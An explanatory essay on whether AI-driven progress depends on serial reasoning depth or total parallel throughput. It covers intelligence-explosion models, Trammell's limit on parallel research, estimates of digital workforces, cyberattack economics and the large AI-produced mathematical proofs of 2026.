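Automated laboratories could have far more researchers than past ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, the range is two million to 200 million, while leading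 companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models.

### How fast the limit rises

Suppose a laboratory has automated its research and buys no more chips. Each time its software becomes twice as good, it can run twice as many copies. Ideas also get harder to find, so suppose it then needs 1.6 times as much effort to keep up the same pace. In the standard model, the number of copies grows faster than the effort required, so each doubling of software quality takes 80% as long as the last.

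Trammell's limit changes this result if it rises more slowly than the number of copies. The table assumes that the laboratory is at the limit from the start, that progress is proportional to usable effort, and that the first doubling takes six months.

| Rise in the limit with each doubling of software | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 80% of the last | 27 months |
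| 1.8 times | 89% of the last | 37 months |
| 1.6 times | same as the last | 60 months |
| 1.4 times | 114% of the last | 118 months |

Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once, but progress won't keep accelerating. The last row of the table adds a fourth case, in which the limit rises too slowly even for steady growth.

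Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but he disputes the usual evidence for one, and especially the forecasts of its timing. If software has improved more slowly than the research inputs behind it, his model doesn't predict an explosion either. If it has improved faster, forecasters also need to know how quickly the limit rises, which he says researchers have barely studied.

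### A tree of discoveries

A laboratory can't avoid the limit by trying everything at once, so researchers have to use early results to decide what to try later. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a cube too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

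Many experiments also contain long sequences of steps, as in a training run, where each adjustment to the model starts from the previous one. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. The other limit comes from the researchers themselves, since a million of them help only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find.

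A toy example separates the effect of faster researchers from the effect of more researchers. Suppose a field consists of 100 discoveries that each take a team one month, and the longest chain in which each discovery depends on the previous one is 20 discoveries long. The table compares the time needed to make all 100, assuming no coordination overhead, with the time predicted by a constant λ of 0.4.

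| Teams | Time in the tree | Time with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 months | 100 months |
| 10 | 20 to 28 months | 40 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 20 months | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 20 months | 12 days |

With up to about 56 teams, the formula never predicts faster progress than the tree allows. An economist with data only on smaller groups could fit a λ of 0.4 and see no sign of a limit.

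A team that works thirty times faster at every step finishes in 3.3 months. Thirty ordinary teams can do as much work per month, but they still need at least 20 months because some steps must be done one after another.

This result depends on the team being faster in every step. Faster thinking shortens only the part of the chain that consists of thinking. If half of each month is spent on a training run that the team can't speed up, the fast team needs about 52 months, and a hundred ordinary teams easily beat it.

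In real fields, no one knows in advance which discoveries depend on which, and a new method can change the longest chain of dependent discoveries. In the Fermat project, agents could prove a theorem before anyone had proved the statements it relied on. Experimental researchers can do something similar by guessing the result of one experiment and starting the next before the first finishes, but they lose that work if the guess is wrong.

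### A minimum time for each round

Waiting also limits the feedback loop as a whole, because each AI system must be finished before it can help to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time around this loop the *generation time*. In the standard equations, accelerating progress reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that when AI improves in steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

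He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does all the research on faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. A minimum time per doubling rules out infinite speed but still allows extremely fast progress. If the minimum is one month, the doublings get shorter for just under four years and then settle at one a month, which makes computers about 4,000 times faster every year.

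Ord thinks a minimum time for each round is very likely, because every kind of improvement seems to need a certain amount of time. If there were no limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, a growing workforce could still make each round's improvement bigger than the last, and progress would stay faster than exponential. If Trammell's limit also applies, improvements can keep growing this way only while the limit keeps rising.

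Leading developers' training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow an explosion. A company can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either method can save. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

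### Ideas that take years

Theoretical work needs no training runs, but some of it may still have to be done in a long sequence. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) argued this about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In his toy model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Adding researchers therefore cannot bring the total time below 25 years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves too little time to solve alignment, even if doing so completes all 900 years of parallel work.

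Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made up the numbers, but he supports the general idea with examples from history. He finds it hard to imagine anything like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry unless some researcher withdraws for several years to rebuild the concepts. He also thinks that fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts, until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. A field that needed three such changes could hardly complete them in five years. By contrast, many people can study the behavior of existing AI systems at the same time.

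One reader replied that nearly all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide, as rapid progress in wartime shows. Another answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody knows how.

Others questioned whether the argument justifies giving priority to serial work, since people may need the results of parallel research to find out which work is serial. Rough alignment techniques might also be enough for AI at about human level, which could then help to align its successors. In that case, nobody would need to complete the 25-year pieces of research before powerful AI arrived.

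Participants in the online discussion *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggested taking chores off theorists' hands and giving them expert tutors, which would help each researcher work faster. One proposed funding a hundred or a thousand small teams in the hope that 1% succeed. This would improve the odds that some team finishes, but it wouldn't reduce the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

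An AI running at 50 times human speed might do 25 years of thought in six months. But it would have to keep a single line of thought on track for the equivalent of 25 years, and according to METR's November 2026 figures, leading models can complete tasks that take people about a week. If Soares's argument is right, how long an AI can sustain a line of reasoning therefore matters at least as much as how fast it runs.

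### How much would the limit matter?

Trammell accepts that copies of a model may be much easier to coordinate than people, and he expects a large one-time rise in the limit when machines take over research. He adds that the limit would still be finite.

The height of the limit matters as much as how fast it rises, however, because a large enough jump in the limit could make it irrelevant. Take the example in which the number of copies doubles with each doubling of software while the limit rises only 1.6 times, and suppose the limit starts a hundred times higher than the number of copies. The copies catch up after about 21 doublings, when the software is more than a million times better. Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of the remaining room for better software is also a factor of a million, so the explosion could be over before the limit had any effect. If the limit starts only ten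 times higher, the copies reach it after about ten doublings, when the software is about a thousand times better.

Trammell also names better judgment as a separate way to speed up research. Suppose each of 20 successive discoveries takes three experiments in a row, because researchers guess wrong twice before they guess right. Researchers who always guess right the first time would need 20 experiments in a row instead of 60. Training copies to think differently, which Trammell expects to become possible, would reduce duplicated work and so raise the limit on how many can work together, but a three-month training run would still take three months.

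Tom Davidson, who helped develop the standard approach, has continued to find that explosions are possible. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth argue from past data that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of other research. The economy reaches a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But those bottlenecks are tasks that machines can't yet do. Trammell's limit would apply even after machines could do every task, so the simulation doesn't settle his question.

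The paper by Chan and colleagues, which Davidson also co-wrote, cites Trammell and partly agrees with him. Economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, and the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor. Taken literally, they imply that infinite labor would produce infinite progress, which is impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence.

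Even so, the paper's main calculation depends on a very optimistic λ of 1.40, the average across three areas of AI research. With that value, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many would make it nearly 16,000 times as fast. If λ were half as large and ideas got harder to find only half as quickly, the returns to research effort (r) would be the same, but the tenfold rise would take about 32 months.

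The 1.40 comes from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, but they warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that applying the model far outside the conditions it was fitted to is likely to mislead, partly because real research can't be divided without limit. For two of the three areas, the range for r also extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

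### Tests on the NanoGPT speedrun

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and recording how much progress each group makes. He suggests NanoGPT training, the subject of the speedrun on which METR measured expenditure horizons. If λ were constant at 0.4, each tenfold increase in the number of agents would multiply progress by 2.5. If there is a limit, progress would stop rising at some group size, and researchers could see whether better coordination software changes that size.

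The experiment has to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. Suppose a thousand agents make no more progress in five days than a hundred do. The thousand may be duplicating one another's work, or there may be few improvements left that agents of their ability can find. One way to tell would be to let the hundred agents continue for fifty days. If they keep finding improvements, crowding probably held back the larger group. If they stall where the larger group did, the difficulty of the problem or the agents' limited ability is a better explanation. METR's agents found their improvements early and then stalled, so this outcome is a real possibility.

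The larger groups would also need proportionally more chips, or the test would mostly measure how long agents wait to run experiments. The researchers would have to repeat the measurements of the best programs, as in METR's test.

The full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the speedrun's history to see whether the improvements are separable or depend on one another. If two changes each cut training time by 10% alone and together cut it by 19%, contributors could have found them at the same time. If one change helps only when the other is already in place, contributors probably had to find them in order. Tracing these links through the whole record would give the longest chain of dependent improvements, and so an estimate of how much faster a larger group could have gone.

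This method could make the history look more parallel than it was. A contributor may think of a change only after seeing somebody else's, even if the two changes work independently in the code. The method would also reveal little about the failed experiments that taught contributors what not to try.

*GitSwarm* (October 2026) came closer to the experiment with groups of agents. It describes agents that work for hours on shared research tasks and save their experiments in a common repository for later agents to build on. In one study, based on the small open-source chatbot NanoChat, the agents began from several starting points with different amounts of computing power.

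The paper points out that steady improvement doesn't show how much the agents gained from one another's discoveries. To measure this, researchers would have to trace which experiments influenced later decisions. They could also run the same number of agents without access to the repository. Repeating both versions with ten, a hundred and a thousand agents would show how much sharing helps and at what group size adding agents stops helping.

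## Which forecasts depend on serial depth and which on total throughput?

Experiments with larger and larger groups of agents would show how far extra copies can make up for a lack of serial depth. Until someone runs them, a reader can work out whether a forecast depends on depth or total throughput by changing its inputs one at a time.

### A test for any forecast

We can test whether a forecast depends on serial depth or total throughput by changing each separately. To change serial depth, we hold total throughput fixed and either run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed or let each copy carry through a chain of reasoning ten times as long. To change throughput, we run ten times as many copies with the same speed and reasoning depth. The forecast depends on serial depth if the first change moves its date or size, and on throughput if the second does.

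A company's forecast that AI will translate its 100,000 manuals by March depends on total throughput. If one copy takes an hour per manual, a thousand copies need 100 hours, as do a hundred copies that are ten times as fast. Ten thousand copies at the original speed need only ten hours. A forecast that AI will trace a fault through 200 dependent steps depends instead on serial reasoning depth. If no copy can get past step 50, using more copies or faster ones won't help.

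The table applies the test to five kinds of forecast. The time-horizon row assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months. The intelligence-explosion row uses the basic research formula with λ = 0.7, equal weights on labor and compute, and no extra chips for experiments.

| Forecast | Each copy 10 times as fast, a tenth as many | Each copy can reason 10 times as long | 10 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
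| Number of digital workers | No change | More kinds of work count | 10 times as many |
| Number of routine cyberattacks | Little change | Little change | Up to 10 times as many |
| Date of a one-month time horizon | No change | A year earlier | No change |
| Pace of a software intelligence explosion | 1.4 times as fast | Starts sooner | 2.2 times as fast |
| Date a new drug reaches patients | Little change | Little change | Little change |

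### Counts of digital workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI can already do. It starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day, a figure it reaches both from the company's roughly 480,000 chips for running models and from the number of messages ChatGPT users send.

Epoch AI then divides by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day, which it estimates in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses METR's tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work. That comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates seven million workers,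 with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

This calculation does not include serial speed. Either 4.4 million copies writing 50 tokens a second or 440,000 copies writing 500 would produce nineteen trillion tokens a day, and the count is seven million in both cases. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that it ignored how fast the AI systems run.

On real chips, speed affects the count, because chips produce less text in total when copies run faster. In the benchmark figures for Kimi K3, a chip produced about 6.6 times as many tokens at its most economical setting as when each user got 200 tokens a second. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's chips, seven million workers at the economical setting would become about one million fast ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every user gets at least 35 output tokens a second before estimating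 how many tokens the world's most advanced Nvidia chips could serve.

The number of tokens AI needs to do a day's work matters even more. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI has probably automated the easiest tasks first. Work that needs more context or judgment, or that is harder to divide, could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens per working day. At 100 million, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would support only 190,000 workers. Anyone who wants early warning of a large digital workforce should therefore track both the number of chips and the number of tokens AI uses per successful day of work on the hardest tasks it can do.

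Counts also differ in how they define a worker. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world total at 6.8 million in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. It defines a digital employee as one that writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second for 160 hours. One of its three methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI providers, while Epoch AI starts mainly from what the chips could produce.

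Forecasters sometimes confuse the number of workers with their speed. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI companies would be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed. If the 100 million measures total output, the same chips could run at most ten million copies at ten times human speed. If it is the number of copies, their total output would be that of at least a billion people, which requires at least ten times the throughput.

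### Cheaper work and more attacks

Forecasts of job losses from cheaper AI depend mainly on total throughput. Epoch AI compares the $50 to $100 an employer might pay a software engineer for an hour of debugging with the $1 to $10 GPT-5 would cost for the same task. An employer with a million such tasks saves money whether a few fast copies or many slow ones do them.

The number of chips limits how many digital workers can run at once. The world's workforce, about 3.6 billion people, is roughly 500 times as large as Epoch AI's figure of seven million digital workers. If the number of chips doubled every year and nothing else changed, the number of digital workers would take about nine years to match the human workforce. It would take less time if software became more efficient and more time if the tasks were harder.

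Serial reasoning depth determines which tasks AI can do. Suppose 90% of a job is short tasks and 10% is long investigations that AI cannot finish. AI can take over the short tasks as tokens get cheaper, but people still have to do the investigations, whatever the token price. The most useful early measurement is the full cost of an acceptable result across all the tasks in a job, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

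Mass cyberattacks also depend mainly on total throughput. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Suppose an agent spends $5 on each target and gets into one organization in 200. An attacker can try 10,000 organizations for $50,000 and break into 50 of them. Ten times as many copies would break into 500, at least until the poorly protected targets ran out. Speed does matter when an attacker exploits a newly published flaw, because the attack has to come before the organization fixes it.

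A prediction that AI will break into one well-defended network depends much more on depth. AISI's simulated attack on a company has 32 steps, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. A forecaster who expects "more AI cyberattacks" should say whether that means mass attacks on ordinary organizations or rarer, more damaging attacks on well-defended ones. The best early sign of mass attacks is the average cost of a successful break-in at an ordinary organization. Single runs on long simulated attacks are better evidence about the rarer kind.

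### Dates read off time horizons

Kwa and colleagues' projection of when models will reach a one-month time horizon depends almost entirely on serial reasoning depth. Running more or faster copies doesn't change the horizon. A model that could handle tasks ten times as long would bring the date forward by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. Compute still matters indirectly, because training with more of it produces better models and a larger token budget raises the measured horizon.

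The AI Futures Project's forecast of when its Automated Coder will arrive is harder to classify, because its three methods don't all depend on the same thing. Extrapolating time horizons depends on serial depth. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue depends more on total throughput, since a company can earn more by doing more short tasks for more customers. Coding uplift can rise with either, because programmers get faster if their agents can take on longer assignments or if each programmer runs ten agents instead of two.

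If recent gains in uplift and revenue came mostly from running more agents, the trends could continue for a while and then stall when they reach jobs that require a long sequence of dependent steps. Companies could help forecasters distinguish these gains from gains in serial depth by reporting the typical length of the assignments their agents complete without help, alongside the speed-up.

Predictions that AI will do months-long projects alone have a related ambiguity, because "alone" can mean without people or without other copies. The Fermat agents needed little human direction to finish a job that, according to Anthropic, people had expected to take years. That fulfils a prediction about AI working without people, but it says little about how long one copy can keep a project on track. In a smaller test, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three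 primes theorem in three days, working together through the same platform. (The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.)

Work that can't be divided among parallel copies gives better evidence of serial depth. In a good test project, each result would determine what to try next, no program could check the intermediate steps, and evaluators would have timed skilled people on the whole job. METR has only a few human timings for tasks longer than a day, so the measurement most relevant to these forecasts is the least certain.

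### An explosion needs both

In forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, serial depth mainly affects when the explosion begins, and total throughput mainly affects how fast it goes. The feedback loop starts only when AI can do a researcher's whole job, including projects in which each experiment builds on the last. After that, adding copies or making them faster speeds up progress, and at equal throughput, fewer fast copies do better than many slow ones.

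Training runs can take months no matter how many researchers there are. Forethought estimates that language models become twice as efficient to train and run about every six months, and suggests such gains could keep shortening training runs. But a run can't use improvements that arrive after it starts. If software progress became ten times as fast, efficiency would double every 18 days, and a three-month run would be five doublings out of date by the time it ended.

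Putting a raw count of digital workers into a forecast like this would overstate how much research speeds up, because their work overlaps. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, so its seven million digital workers would be 700 times as many. With λ at 0.7, they count as 98 times the labor, and with λ at 0.4, only 14 times. A shortage of chips for experiments, or a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, would lower these figures further.

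The best early evidence would be how a lab's research pace changes as it adds agents. Growth in the number of agents or in their time horizon would not be enough. If a company doubled its research agents, kept the same chips for experiments and saw its pace rise by only a few percent, the part of the forecast that depends on throughput would look weak. Some of METR's estimates for Anthropic measure its pace, but outsiders don't know how many agents produced it.

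### Fields that wait for the physical world

Many forecasts about medicine, energy and manufacturing depend on neither serial depth nor total throughput. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and one of those years is work a computer can do. If AI did that part instantly, the drug would still take nine years. A million more copies would not shorten a trial that follows patients for three years.

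AI could still improve the results of drug trials without shortening the trials. If better designs raised the success rate from one drug in ten to one in five, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. This gain would come from better judgment about which drug to test, and a forecaster would see it in success rates long before trials got any shorter.

Forecasts of throughput also depend on physical work. Epoch AI bases the case for explosive economic growth on companies being able to double the number of AI chips much faster than a country can double its population. Factories have to make those chips, and power stations have to supply their electricity. For these forecasts, the share of a project's time spent on physical steps is a better guide than any benchmark score because, by Amdahl's law, it limits how much time AI could save.

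### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is harder to classify than any of these fields. A computer can check a formal proof, so one long run, thousands of independent attempts and a large team can all produce the same accepted result. If a developer publishes only the proof, readers can't tell which of these approaches produced it.

The table gives developers' published figures for three large projects. The first two produced new mathematics, and the Fermat project formalized a known proof. The last column shows the time one copy would need to write the same number of tokens at 50 tokens a second.

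| Project | Output tokens | Agents | Time taken | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function (August 2026) | 31 million | about 60 | 1.5 days for the main session | 7 days |
| Navier–Stokes equations (September 2026) | 130 billion | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 82 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | 6 billion | dozens | 11 days | 3.8 years |

The August result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which states that a certain function's zeros, or at least those that matter for the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on one line. Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After another prompt, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half.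 They ran thousands of numerical checks, refereed one another's work and proved the result again from scratch.

The first stage was a broad search that failed, and the second went much further into the problem. But the team's throughput was modest. Even if the second stage produced all 31 million tokens, one copy writing 240 tokens a second could have produced them in the same day and a half, and OpenAI already sells access to faster models. Sixty agents may have helped by checking one another, but the project doesn't show that the result required them.

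The Navier–Stokes project was about 4,000 times as large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, meaning that speeds in a fluid that starts out smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

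OpenAI combined parallel attempts, teamwork and a sequence of stages. Separate groups of agents worked on different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some trying to prove that the equations always behave well and others that they don't. Agents could communicate within their group. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used its Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such ideas.

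The published figures set a rough limit on how deep the successful line of work could have been. Ten thousand agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, so each wrote about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, the longest possible serial chain is about 13 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the total. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so each agent worked for about 20 minutes between messages on average.

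None of this shows that the proof needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI has not published a run with fewer, and it switched to a better version of its model partway through. According to Quanta Magazine, the approach also relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built solutions that break down, but only with an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. So the remaining chain of steps may have been much shorter than the history of the problem suggests.

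Other announcements omit the number of failures. Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but not how many others it had tried without success. If it tried 100 problems at up to $2,000 each and solved ten, each solution cost up to $20,000. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 results at once in October. Because these are separate problems, more copies could produce more results, so the total is partly a measure of throughput. To tell whether a better model or more attempts produced the results, readers would need to know how many problems OpenAI tried.

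### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that he has not disclosed how much computing they used. The best evidence on how they found the proof is his letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

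Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two methods from a simplified setting and found the right situation to apply them to. Claude then far outpaced him. His timeline begins on October 6, with a result announced by OpenAI, and ends on November 16. Each discovery seems to have made the next one possible, with a person choosing the direction early on. This is the strongest hint of serial depth among the November proofs, but we can't tell from the letter how many failed lines of work ran alongside the successful one.

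The formal proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). At the Fermat project's average of about 460 tokens per line, one copy would need five years to write it. Many copies almost certainly shared that work, as they did in the Fermat project, even if the central idea came from a single conversation.

Three days after that announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Roughly, this means that some formulas that are easy to describe take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that Anthropic's result is slightly stronger but that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques. If so, the two labs probably duplicated a good deal of work, which is the kind of overlap λ is supposed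 to capture.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. At 460 tokens a line, one copy could write that much Lean in about eight days. A single agent could therefore have done the whole job, but so could a thousand, and knowing which model was used doesn't tell us how many copies ran.

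Famous problems differ in how much breadth they need. The same post by Aaronson describes a result that probably took far less computing than Navier–Stokes. Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that anyone can pay to use, run at its high-effort settings.

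### What the proofs mean for other forecasts

Forecasters did not expect these results. Williams reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz shows that just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in 2035.

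Time horizons would not have predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, because METR's November figures put leading models at about a week of human work, and mathematicians had worked on the problem since 1859. But most of that effort went into approaches that failed. The chain of steps in the successful proof may be far shorter than the search that led to it, and many copies can share a search when a computer can check the answer.

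The theorists whom Mowshowitz and Williams discuss disagree about how widely these methods will work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, argues that they should work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Both could be right if the proofs came mainly from breadth. Broad search with a reliable checker would carry over to tasks with a clear test score, like speeding up a training program, but not to a long project whose early mistakes appear only at the end. If the proofs came mainly from depth, they also support earlier dates for months-long work and for the start of an intelligence explosion.

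Forecasts of the next big result also depend on what produced the recent proofs. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets raised the chance of someone settling the P versus NP question before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week, which he considers an overreaction. If the proofs came from many parallel attempts, a company could raise the odds considerably by spending ten times as much. If they needed longer chains of reasoning than earlier models could manage, the odds depend more on how quickly the next models improve.

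OpenAI could settle part of this by testing Navier–Stokes at different compute budgets, as it did for the unit distance problem. It could give the same internal model the same starting material, without the finished proof, and run it several times each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. If 100 agents also succeeded when given more time, the proof would mainly be evidence of depth. If only the largest group ever succeeded within the time allowed, the success would be mostly due to breadth. Each large run would cost several million dollars, though the smaller runs would cost far less.
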